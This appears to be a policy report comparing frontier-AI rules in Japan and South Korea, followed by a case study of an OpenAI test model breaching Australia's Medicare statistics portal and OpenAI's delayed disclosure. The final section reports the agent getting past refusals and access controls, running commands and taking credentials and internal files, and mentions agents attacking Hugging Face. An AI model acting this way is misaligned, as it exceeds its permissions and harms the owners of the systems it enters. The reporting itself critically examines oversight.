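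### The Hiroshima Process

Japan has had more success getting developers to describe their safety practices voluntarily. When Japan chaired the G7 in 2023, the group launched the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code is voluntary, like the Seoul commitments, and its 11 actions include assessing risks before and after release, publishing a system's abilities and limits, sharing information about incidents, and protecting model weights.

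The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Developers fill in a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers. The questions fall into seven areas:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages those risks and secures its systems
- what it publishes about its systems
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
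- how it helps people recognise AI-generated content
- what safety research it supports
- how it tries to benefit society more widely

The OECD named 13 developers that had pledged to take part in the first round. Six were American, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and seven were Japanese, including NTT, NEC, Fujitsu and SoftBank. Twenty organisations had submitted responses by the time the OECD reviewed them in September 2025.

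Readers can compare companies' claims across twenty reports, but no outside body audits those claims. The questions cover how a developer deals with risk but set no level of risk at which it must withhold a model. The framework is therefore better at spreading good practice among willing companies than at identifying careless ones.

The reports could soon matter more, because Anthropic has asked the Japanese government to count them towards any legal duty to report, so that a developer could meet several countries' requirements with one document. Companies might also answer more carefully if the law punished false answers. But periodic reports on a company's general practices can't replace prompt warnings about particular incidents.

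### Why Japan thought it could do without fines

The government study group that prepared the Act recognised that penalties make rules easier to enforce. According to ASCII.jp, which quotes the group's reasoning, it avoided them because they might hold back the industry and because legislators would need time to define exactly what was forbidden, which would make the law inflexible. The group also argued that a duty written into law has some effect even without a penalty. It wanted to reserve regulation for problems that companies could not be expected to solve voluntarily.

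Compliance without fines is more plausible in Japan than in many countries because companies and ministries deal with each other constantly. Firms may treat a ministry's guidance as an order, and they also help to make policy. Cabinet Office minutes from September 2025 list executives from Sakana AI, ABEJA, Sony and NEC as members of the government's AI panel. A company with a seat on that panel would have a lot to lose by ignoring an official request, even without a legal penalty.

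Close ties with companies can also make officials too lenient, because the companies that a rule would burden help decide whether Japan needs it. The arrangement works best when a company wants something from the government and expects to keep wanting it.

Foreign developers have less to lose than domestic ones. OpenAI works with the Digital Agency on AI tools for civil servants, so Japanese officials have some influence over it, but most of its business is elsewhere. People in Japan can download a DeepSeek model without the company dealing with a ministry. Reputation also constrains foreign developers less, since a warning in Tokyo might drive away a domestic supplier's best customers but have little effect on a developer in California.

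SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, told the working group that rules that did not reach foreign services would burden the domestic companies that take precautions. Members of the group had raised the same worry at their first meeting on 28 October. Some also thought it might be time for Japan to require certain disclosures by law, as 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) reports.

### The November 2026 proposal

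On 27 November, a government panel outlined a draft bill to strengthen the Act, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. The bill would keep the voluntary approach for most AI and add duties for a narrow group of services. The details in the right-hand column below come from Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026).

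| | Act in force | Proposed amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Anyone who develops, sells or uses AI in business | Providers of high-performance services with enough users in Japan to pose a risk, wherever the provider is based |
| Safety | No specific duty | Block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats |
| Reporting | Cooperate with inquiries, with no penalty for refusing | Tell the government about serious harm or a concrete risk of it, and answer its requests for reports |
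| If the company does not comply | Guidance, advice and possibly publicity | A recommendation, then an order, then a penalty |

If a foreign developer's chatbot helped users break into company networks, officials would first recommend a correction. If the developer ignored the recommendation without a valid reason, they could order it to act. The developer could face a penalty only after defying that order, though it could also be penalized for refusing a request for reports. Akihisa Shiozaki, a vice-minister at the Cabinet Office, said the rules are meant to let the state gather enough information about AI when necessary or urgent, VOV reports.

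The proposal fits that purpose well because it would let officials respond when a company refuses to answer. It would do less to stop a developer from cutting its safety tests short. A company could release a model early, win customers, and fix the problem when officials told it to, without paying a fine. At the working group's first meeting, members raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake, but the group's November outline favoured indirect penalties.

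It is less clear whether companies would be penalized for failing to report incidents. The 18 November outline includes penalties for breaking the duty to report, but according to Infobae, the later draft would punish a company only for defying an order or a request. If so, a developer that concealed an incident might face no penalty until officials learned enough to ask about it. The deadline for reporting is also undecided. The draft cites California's usual 15 days and the 72 hours planned in New York and Illinois as possible models.

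The government also hasn't settled the size of the fine. The newspaper Nikkei reported a maximum of 100 million yen, or about $627,000, but the official draft gives no figure. California's maximum is $1 million, and the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, 3% would be $300 million, nearly 500 times the figure Nikkei reported. A fine of $627,000 would affect such a company mainly through bad publicity, which the government can already create without a fine.

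The developers consulted on 11 November disagreed about how much Japan should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported government oversight of frontier developers, including mandatory incident reports and a risk report every six months. It already publishes such reports, so the rule would burden it less than some of its rivals. Google opposed any duties that apply before release and wanted incident reporting limited mainly to cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. Under Google's version, a developer would probably not have to tell Japanese authorities about an agent that escaped from a test in California and attacked an American company, even if the same model already had millions of Japanese users.

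Officials have not decided how capable a model must be before the duties apply, or whether to measure capability by computation. They are also considering whether they need the power to inspect companies' premises. The AI Safety Institute might carry out technical investigations. Open-weight models pose another difficulty because the duties would fall on service providers, and a person who runs a downloaded model at home may have no provider for officials to question. The government plans to consult the public before submitting a bill to parliament's ordinary session in 2027.

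## South Korea's binding duties for the largest models

South Korea already has the kind of law that Japan is still drafting. Its Framework Act on AI, usually called the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026 and places binding duties on companies, including foreign ones. Article 32 requires developers of the largest models to manage severe risks and report to the Ministry of Science and ICT. But two days before the law took effect, a ministry official said no AI system in Korea or abroad met the conditions for those duties.

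### Three tracks in one law

The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024. According to *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, South Korea was the first country to put its AI strategy, industrial policy and regulation into a single statute. Most of the Act is about promoting AI. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists 46 articles in the amended version, and only six of them, Articles 31 to 36, place binding duties on AI businesses.

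Eichen, in an article for the privacy association IAPP, divides those duties into three tracks.

| Track | AI covered | Who has the duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Generative and high-impact AI | The company that offers the service to users | Tell users about the AI in advance and label its output |
| High-impact AI | AI in listed fields that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights | Developers and service providers, each for its own stage | Risk plan, explanations, user protection, human oversight and records |
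| High-performance AI | The largest models, under Article 32 | The developer, or a company that substantially modifies the model | Manage risks, respond to incidents and report to the ministry |

The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that one system can fall under both the high-impact and the high-performance rules.

The law's transparency duties affect the most companies. A chatbot operator must tell people that they are using AI and label content they can download or share. For ordinary content, the label can be invisible and embedded in the file if the operator also gives a notice people can read, but a realistic deepfake always needs a label people can perceive. The broadcaster SBS reported a ministry estimate that the law covers about 1,800 of South Korea's about 2,500 AI companies.

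The high-impact track covers fields such as energy, healthcare, hiring and lending. CSET's translation of the Act also lists the assessment of schoolchildren and government decisions about public services. According to SBS, however, the ministry said in January that only self-driving vehicles at Level 4 or above, which need no human driver ready to take over, currently qualified.

### What Article 32 requires of a developer

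A developer covered by Article 32 must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life cycle. It must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. It must submit the results of both the risk work and the incident system to the ministry. The law firm Cooley adds that the developer may also have to introduce user protection measures.

According to Eichen, the ministry's guidelines describe a process in which the developer first looks for errors, bias, security flaws and ways to misuse the model, drawing on research, past incidents and red-team tests. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams then judges how severe and how likely each risk is. The developer reduces the most serious risks first, and its plans need stricter approval as the risk rises. It then repeats the assessment to see whether the measures worked, and updates its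 assessments every quarter.

The developer must file its documents within three months of determining that a model meets the conditions. It must file again within a month if a modification raises the risk or if it discovers a new risk.

If a developer finds that its covered model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, it must record the risk, add safeguards, test again and tell the ministry. A company that kept its Seoul pledge would take similar steps, but under the law a public authority receives the results. Article 32 doesn't set a level of risk at which the developer must withhold the model, whereas the Seoul pledge asks companies to set one themselves. The developer can still release the model unless the ministry intervenes. Cooley notes that the ministry can order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety.

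Guidelines are not legally binding, so in August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a notice that would turn much of this detail into rules. BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, described the draft in its response. Developers would have to report any fault in an AI system, or similar event, that caused actual harm to life, physical safety or fundamental rights, or serious harm to public safety.

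Developers would report an incident in three stages. The first report is due within 24 hours of learning of the incident. The second, on the initial response, is due within seven days of the first report. The third is due within 15 days of the first report and must explain the cause, the extent of the damage and how the developer will prevent a repeat.

### The conditions for a covered model

The Enforcement Decree, which the president signed on 21 January according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, supplies the conditions. A model must meet all three:

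- its developers used at least 10²⁶ FLOP in total to train it
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology
- it could have broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights

The Decree's threshold of 10²⁶ operations counts the total arithmetic used to train a model. Some English accounts, including those of Eichen and the Stimson Center, describe it instead as 10²⁶ operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed. A data centre that sustained 10²⁰ operations per second would reach the threshold in a million seconds, or about 12 days, and a slower one would take longer.

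Developers can estimate the training compute of a language model with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token, which in many recent models are only a small share of the total. The 6 comes from training, which takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction from each token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

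Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 9% of the threshold.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | 9% |
| 100 billion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 18% |
| 100 billion | About 167 trillion | 10²⁶ | 100% |
| 500 billion | About 33 trillion | 10²⁶ | 100% |

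A company can therefore train a very capable model without reaching the threshold. The largest Chinese training runs seem to have reached only about a fifth of it, so Article 32 probably doesn't cover the Chinese open-weight models that anyone in South Korea can download.

### What the count leaves out

The rule of thumb covers a model's initial training on text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of extra computation because the model attempts tasks many times. The estimates in the table could therefore be too low for recent models.

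The legal count of training computation is probably broader. Under the draft notice, developers would count all computation related to training, such as preparing data and fine-tuning the model, but could exclude computation that did not substantially contribute to the model's performance. Reinforcement learning would seem to count, although BSA complains that the draft doesn't define a substantial contribution.

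The definition could decide whether the law applies. A developer might use 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for initial training and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold. If the developer successfully argued that half of the reinforcement learning contributed nothing, the total would fall to 9 × 10²⁵ and Article 32 would not apply to the model.

The threshold also does not count the computation people use to run a model after training. A model may do much better on a hard problem if it has more time, or if hundreds of copies work together as agents, but its training compute stays the same.

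### Is any model covered?

At a press briefing on 20 January, Kim Kyung-man, who heads the ministry's AI policy office, said that no AI system in Korea or abroad met the criteria for high-performance AI, ZDNet Korea reported. He described Article 32 as preparation for much more powerful systems in future.

This still seems to have been true for South Korean developers at the end of July, judging by the estimates Schwab and colleagues used.

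It is less clear whether Article 32 covers foreign developers' models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra surely uses state-of-the-art technology, and its Critical rating for cyber capabilities suggests that it could seriously affect public safety. Coverage would then depend on its training compute, but the leading American developers often do not disclose the figures needed to estimate it.

The developer first decides whether its model is covered, and it sends its documents to the ministry rather than the public. A Korean hospital using a foreign model therefore has no easy way to find out whether the developer considers the model covered. The ministry could help by publishing a list of covered models, without revealing anyone's exact training compute.

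### Foreign developers and small fines

The Act applies to AI systems abroad if they affect users or the market in South Korea. A foreign company without an address or office there must also appoint a local representative if it meets any one of three tests, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
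- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year

A company fined for ignoring a suspension or corrective order may also need a representative, who answers the government's questions and is legally responsible for safety reports.

The fines are small, at most 30 million won (about $21,000). Cooley lists the grounds as failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, refusing an inspection and disobeying a corrective order. A developer that neglected its risk management under Article 32 would therefore normally face an order first, and a fine only if it disobeyed.

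The maximum fine is 0.3% of the 10 billion won a year that a company must earn from AI services to meet the AI revenue test. It would be a far smaller share of OpenAI's revenue. Even the maximum fine reported for Japan's draft is about 30 times higher. The Korean fine could not outweigh the gain from releasing a model before a competitor does, but an order to suspend the service could, because the developer would lose its Korean customers until it fixed the problem.

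Companies are unlikely to face either penalty for now, because the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year during which it will generally not investigate or fine them. It makes exceptions for serious harm, such as deaths or grave human rights violations. Eichen notes that the ministry can still issue corrective orders during this period.

### What industry objects to

Business groups wanted the duties themselves suspended, as well as a delay in fines. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry rejected calls for a suspension in December 2025 but promised to enforce the duties flexibly.

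ITIF objects to using training compute at all. It argues that compute measures the resources a developer used and doesn't reliably predict how dangerous the model will be. Different kinds of AI also need very different amounts, so a threshold suited to language models may miss a powerful vision model. A developer can make a model much more dangerous with a little fine-tuning. The threshold also goes out of date as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the rate in Anthropic's example of a normal year, then in two years a developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model using about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

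The other two conditions partly answer the first of these points, since they exclude large but harmless models. They do not reduce the other problems. A model must meet all three conditions, so Article 32 does not cover a small model, even one that could help someone make a biological weapon.

ITIF would drop the compute threshold and have South Korea's AI Safety Institute test models after companies deploy them, track failures and publish the results. These tests would catch problems that developers missed, and could cover models of any size. But they would come too late for an open-weight model, and would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test. A compute threshold can apply earlier, because developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts. The government could combine the two, using compute to decide which developers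 must prepare in advance and test results to decide which of them need to do more.

ITIF also thinks the rules for high-impact AI will produce paperwork instead of safety, and wants officials to measure how well systems perform. Measuring performance makes sense for a loan-scoring system, where officials can count the errors. It is harder for severe risks, because a model may work well for months before someone uses it in a catastrophic attack. For those risks, officials have to rely more on whether the developer looked for the danger and tested its safeguards properly.

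BSA's objections are more practical, and some are persuasive. One concerns companies that modify a model they didn't build. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the threshold, and a customer adds 6 × 10²⁴ in fine-tuning, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10²⁶. If the fine-tuning counts as a substantial change and the other conditions are met, the customer takes on all the duties, including assessing risks from the original training, which it never saw, while the developer has none. Under the guidelines, altering a third or more of a model's parameters is one example of a substantial change, but BSA says the draft notice doesn't define the term.

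BSA wants each company to be responsible only for the risks it knows about and controls. CCIA (2025), an American technology industry group, had already asked the ministry to separate the duties of developers from those of companies that build services on their models. Dividing responsibility this way would be fairer to the customer, but it could leave nobody responsible for the original training if a developer deliberately stopped just short of the threshold. The ministry could prevent that by requiring the developer to give the customer its safety records.

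BSA considers both incident-reporting deadlines too short, the 24 hours for a first report and the 15 days for a final one. California normally allows 15 days for a first report, and the EU usually allows the same for serious incidents involving high-risk AI, but both set shorter deadlines for the most severe cases. BSA's objection is stronger against the final deadline, because a company may need more than 15 days to find the cause of a complicated failure and remove the remaining risks, whereas the first report only has to tell the ministry that something happened.

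BSA also asks that the 24 hours start only when a company confirms an incident, since it isn't clear whether a suspicion is enough to start the clock. Companies need a clear starting point, but this one would favour a company that investigates slowly. Starting the clock when a company has good reason to believe an incident occurred would be safer, provided the company could correct its first report later.

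SBS mentioned a survey in which start-ups and other companies said they were burdened by the criteria for high-impact AI, disclosure about datasets and the labelling of AI content. None of these is a duty under Article 32, which is unsurprising because few start-ups could afford to train a model near the threshold. Digital Today also reported industry concern that the cost of labelling could vary with what companies must label and how.

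### Does the law protect the people AI affects?

Korean civil society groups and the national human rights commission argue that the Act gives too little protection to people affected by AI and that its penalties are weak.

The Act's protections may not cover job applicants when an employer uses AI to rank them. The Act distinguishes a user, who receives an AI product or service, from an affected person, whose life, safety or fundamental rights the product or service significantly affects. An employer that buys software to rank applicants appears to be the user, and the applicants are the affected people. The Act provides explanations and other protection for affected people only where the AI is high-impact. At the January briefing, Kim said that tools for recommending job candidates or helping to assess loans are not high-impact if a person makes the final decision.

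According to Eichen, the guidelines make a system more likely to count as high-impact if a person merely approves its recommendations. This distinction is sensible, but a rejected job applicant cannot tell whether the recruiter studied her application or just approved the system's recommendation.

IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the ministry deliberately limited the law's reach. The ministry could have used the Decree to add fields to the high-impact list but chose not to. It also set the compute threshold at ten times the EU's. The ministry calls its approach "minimum regulation". Kim told reporters that he did not think the Act was perfect and that officials would work on amendments while it was in force.

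A reasonable argument for starting narrowly is that officials can learn from a few cases before they supervise thousands of companies. So far they have had very few. A company that is unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the ministry to decide, but the ministry had received only about ten requests by mid-September, according to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun.

### The ministry as sponsor and regulator

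The ministry that enforces Article 32 also helps build South Korean models. The ministry and the presidential AI strategy committee published the country's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028, which aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The plan's 12 areas of work include securing AI models and reforming AI regulation. ITIF reports that the government's AI budget rose from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion won in 2026.

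In September 2026, as American executives called for slower AI development, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote that South Korea "cannot afford" to slow down because it was still catching up, according to The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026). He added that safety work should keep pace with the technology. In November he said the government wanted to obtain world-class AI soon, using models, chips and computing resources that the state and industry had developed together.

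His ministry could face an awkward choice if one of these national models reached 10²⁶ FLOP. For example, the developer's independent assessors might find a serious cyber risk a week before a launch that the minister had promised. The officials who would have to order a delay would work for the minister, who would want the launch to succeed.

Sponsorship also has advantages for safety. The ministry could make safety tests a condition of public money or computing time, even for models below the threshold. It should also know much more about how state-supported models were trained than about how OpenAI's were, but it has more reason to favour the models it supports.

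The AI Safety Institute doesn't remove this conflict. The Act gives it the job of analysing risks, developing safety tests and standards, and working with institutes abroad. The Asia Business Daily reports that the draft Decree also made it responsible for checking technical safety. The institute belongs to the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body, and operates under the science ministry. The ministry has the power to inspect companies and give them orders.

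Some of the institute's work helps companies deal with stricter rules elsewhere. For example, *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서*, by 최, 송 and colleagues, translates and explains the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. If the institute could publish its test results without the ministry's approval, the public would have some protection against a regulator that was too lenient with its own projects.

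### Amendments, bills and the end of the grace period

The assembly first amended the Act on 30 December 2025, before the law took effect. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, some of the changes applied from 22 January 2026 and the rest from 21 July. They promote the use of AI in the public sector and require the government to consider people who have difficulty using AI. A draft decree in May extended this group to job seekers and farmers. The newspaper Edaily reviewed the law's first six months and found that companies were still complaining about the criteria for high-impact AI.

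More amendments could follow. In March 2026 the ministry set up a study group of academics, industry associations and civil society organisations to look for improvements. BSA, a member, expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right test, and asked the ministry to postpone its notice on Article 32 until the group had finished. A delay would spare companies from preparing for rules that might soon change, but it would also leave the details of the duty in non-binding guidelines for longer while models become more dangerous.

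Members of the assembly have proposed changes of their own. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, all of them still pending at the time. Three would deal with gaps in the current law:

- Kim Sung-won's bill would let the government designate and manage models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety.
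- Kim Hyun's bill would require companies to set the limits of an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.
- Jeon Jong-deok's bill would add AI that strongly influences how employers assign and manage workers to the high-impact category.

The first would matter most for frontier AI if it let officials designate a dangerous model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. It would also give them more discretion, so developers would need to know what evidence officials rely on and how to challenge a decision.

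On 21 August, the government adopted national AI ethics principles under Article 27. The developer forum PyTorchKR notes that they are not binding but will form the basis for guidelines in particular fields. *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정…인간중심성·안전성·신뢰성 등 7대 원칙 제시* (정, 2026) reports that the principles ask users, the government and society as a whole, as well as developers, to take part in using AI responsibly. To explain why it needed new principles, the government cited models that had gone beyond their intended scope during tests and reached outside systems.

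On 6 November the strategy committee decided how the government should handle future AI laws. 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that assembly members had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term. The committee wants ministries to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, and to clarify companies' current duties instead of adding more. It would make an exception where AI misuse creates a real danger to people's lives, physical safety or basic rights that existing laws cannot deal with. It also favours a separate law for defence and national security, which the Basic Act doesn't cover.

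This approach makes a broad expansion of Article 32 unlikely unless a serious incident changes the government's mind. The government could still clarify which computation counts or who must report an incident.

The grace period will last until at least January 2027. The ministry aims to finish revising its high-impact guidelines that month, so companies may get clearer criteria just as officials can start investigating and fining them. The strategy committee has set up a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national action plan.

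## OpenAI's delayed disclosure of an Australian government breach

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August and told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, in September. Australia had no rule requiring AI developers to report such incidents, so OpenAI decided whom to tell and when.

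### A question about skin medicines

OpenAI trains and tests its models on research questions meant to be answered from published sources. One question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model given this question was for internal use only and ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026).

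While looking for the spending figures, the model tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, where researchers look up aggregated statistics. The portal rejected some of its requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". It found a way into the non-public part of the service and searched internal files and source code there for the figures.

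Nobody at OpenAI had told it to break in. A researcher who got the same refusal would probably have emailed the agency or given up. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a month later behaved similarly.

### The timeline

Much of what the public knows about the dates comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out the dates in order. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the dates on which OpenAI told the other agencies.

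| Date in Australia (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the Medicare portal at around 4 to 5 am |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion, which it found in a review that followed the Hugging Face attack |
| Early September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and doesn't mention it |
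| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia at 2.42 am, and also tells the Victorian Department of Health |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email at 2.12 pm |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the national cybersecurity agency |
| 18 September | OpenAI tells the New South Wales crime statistics bureau |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute |
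| 24 September | The government announces the breach, and OpenAI tells the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare |
| 29 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |
| 6 October | OpenAI and Anthropic appear before a parliamentary inquiry |

Some reports date the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States.

OpenAI gave notice of the breach 83 days after it happened. For the first 54 days, OpenAI had no record of the intrusion. A reporting law would not have shortened those 54 days, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. The remedy is better monitoring, which OpenAI introduced only after the Hugging Face attack.

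The other 29 days passed after OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach. This period is the test of voluntary disclosure, because the company knew its model had entered a foreign government's system and could have told that government at any time.

OpenAI also chose a slow channel to report the breach. It emailed an address where the public reports flaws in the agency's websites, and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The email disclosed that an OpenAI model had read internal files, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But OpenAI seems to have reported an intrusion by its own system much as an independent researcher would report a bug.

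The government also added delays. Services Australia's staff began to check the claim only after a weekend had passed, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of it until nine days after the email. Some checking was reasonable, since anyone can write to a public inbox. A call from OpenAI to a senior official would have shown much sooner that the message was genuine and important.

### What the model accessed

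OpenAI and the government both say they have found no sign that the model accessed patients' medical records. The portal held aggregated statistics rather than individual files, which makes their account more plausible. Albanese said there was no evidence that the breach extended further into the network.

OpenAI's account of what the model took changed. In its email of 10 September, the company reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. On the day of the government's announcement, a spokesperson mentioned aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI later disclosed in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the model had run commands, written files to the server, and retrieved internal files and credentials as well as statistics.

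The difference over credentials matters because an agency that knows someone has taken credentials can replace them before anyone uses them. OpenAI told ITPro (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*) that it had spent the time before notifying Australia "validating and investigating the facts". It may have discovered more after it sent the email, but in that case four weeks of checking had not established a fact that the agency needed urgently. An early warning followed by a correction would have served Services Australia better.

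### How many government websites?

Published counts range from three to six. In its apology, OpenAI described activity at four agencies, including Services Australia.

| Agency | What OpenAI's models did | Did they reach non-public material? |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Broke into the Medicare statistics service and retrieved files, credentials and statistics | Yes |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Retrieved system settings and logs through a public crime map | Probably, though not individuals' crime records |
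| Victorian Department of Health | Used an access key that had been left exposed to retrieve settings and survey totals | Unclear, because it depends on the agency's access policies |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded statistics, and tried unsuccessfully to get past access controls | Apparently not |

The government first described the incident as one breach and three harmless visits. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported Marles's view that the contact with the other three sites appeared to be "entirely normal". OpenAI later said this contact involved using an exposed key and trying to bypass access controls, which doesn't support the government's description.

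By the October hearing, Information Age had counted at least five federal and state websites. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) refers to a notice from OpenAI about a sixth, though Bot Mutiny is a much weaker source than OpenAI's own statement. The count probably grew because OpenAI was still reviewing old runs. It also depends on whether one includes every site where a model misbehaved or only those it entered. Four agencies is the best-documented total, and Medicare is the only case that both OpenAI and the government have described as unauthorised entry.

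### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI seems to have broken no published promise by waiting. Its Preparedness Framework covers far more serious harm, and the Seoul commitments mention only companies' home governments. The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct is more relevant because it calls on companies to share information about incidents, but it leaves them considerable room to decide what to share and when.

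Testimony from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, suggests that the company had no settled rule for telling a foreign government about such a breach. He told the inquiry that as OpenAI learned what its models had done in Australia, "we were trying to come up with a standard to apply". The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that notifying the authorities was at their discretion.

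OpenAI seems to have still been working out its rule for notifying victims in August, when it already had an incident to disclose. It had reason to prepare one earlier. The Hugging Face attack in July had shown that its agents could break into other organisations' systems, and the review that followed was meant to find more victims, so OpenAI could have expected to need a procedure for telling them.

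Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the inquiry that his company would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it detected this kind of activity. If OpenAI had met that standard, it would have notified Services Australia in August, before Altman met Marles. But Anthropic's assurance is also voluntary, and the company could change it.

### The October hearing

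Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence questioned both companies in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon, who opened with an apology. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon conceded that OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and that the company should have informed those affected much sooner.

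He explained that OpenAI had wanted to know more before it spoke to them. The reasoning has some merit, because a false alarm wastes a security team's time and can frighten the public. But a company can warn an agency privately and say what it hasn't yet established. Kwon accepted this at the hearing, telling the committee that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information".

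Kwon also said that Altman hadn't known about the breach when he met Marles about a week before the email, although others in the company had. If that is right, Altman did not deliberately hide the breach from Marles, but it still reflects badly on OpenAI's internal communication. The security team had recorded an intrusion into an Australian government system about three weeks before the meeting, and nobody told the chief executive before he met the country's deputy prime minister. Kwon agreed that the internal process "could have been much better".

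The committee suggested that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent its email, and Kwon agreed. The voluntary disclosure helps OpenAI's reputation, but Australia's reliance on it is also the strongest reason for a reporting duty. A government that can't detect such intrusions itself depends entirely on the developer's willingness to disclose them.

Both companies said they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. Kwon wanted society's representatives to make more of these choices "so we are not making all these decisions". A legal duty would spare a company from justifying each decision to disclose, and it would also apply to less candid competitors.

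They also had good reasons to be agreeable. Both were awaiting clearance for large Australian data centres where they had agreed to be the main buyers of computing power, and both wanted changes to copyright law. Their support for mandatory reporting may well be sincere, but Australia had more leverage over them then than a host country usually has over a foreign developer.

Orr told the committee that Anthropic had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. That assurance rests on the company's own review of its records. OpenAI's Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites, because other people might use agents to break in deliberately.

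### Why no penalty followed

When Albanese announced the breach, he said there would "obviously be legal consequences", but none had followed by early December. Existing law dealt poorly with both the intrusion and the late notification.

OpenAI faced no penalty for the delay because no rule set a deadline. The United States also has no general system that requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it. OpenAI's email would have missed three deadlines under discussion or in force in other jurisdictions. Counting from 12 August, a 24-hour deadline like the one in South Korea's draft would have required a first report by 13 August. New York's planned 72 hours would have ended on 15 August, and California's usual 15 days on 27 August.

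But a deadline only helps if the law counts the event as an incident. An intrusion that exposed some statistics and internal files might not be harmful enough to qualify under South Korea's draft. To cover a case like this, a law would have to require reports of unauthorised access by an AI system even when nobody has been hurt.

The intrusion itself looks more like something the law already forbids. ITPro notes that Australia's cybercrime law prohibits computer intrusions, and Marles said the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. But to prove a hacking offence, prosecutors normally have to show that someone meant to gain access and knew they had no right to it.

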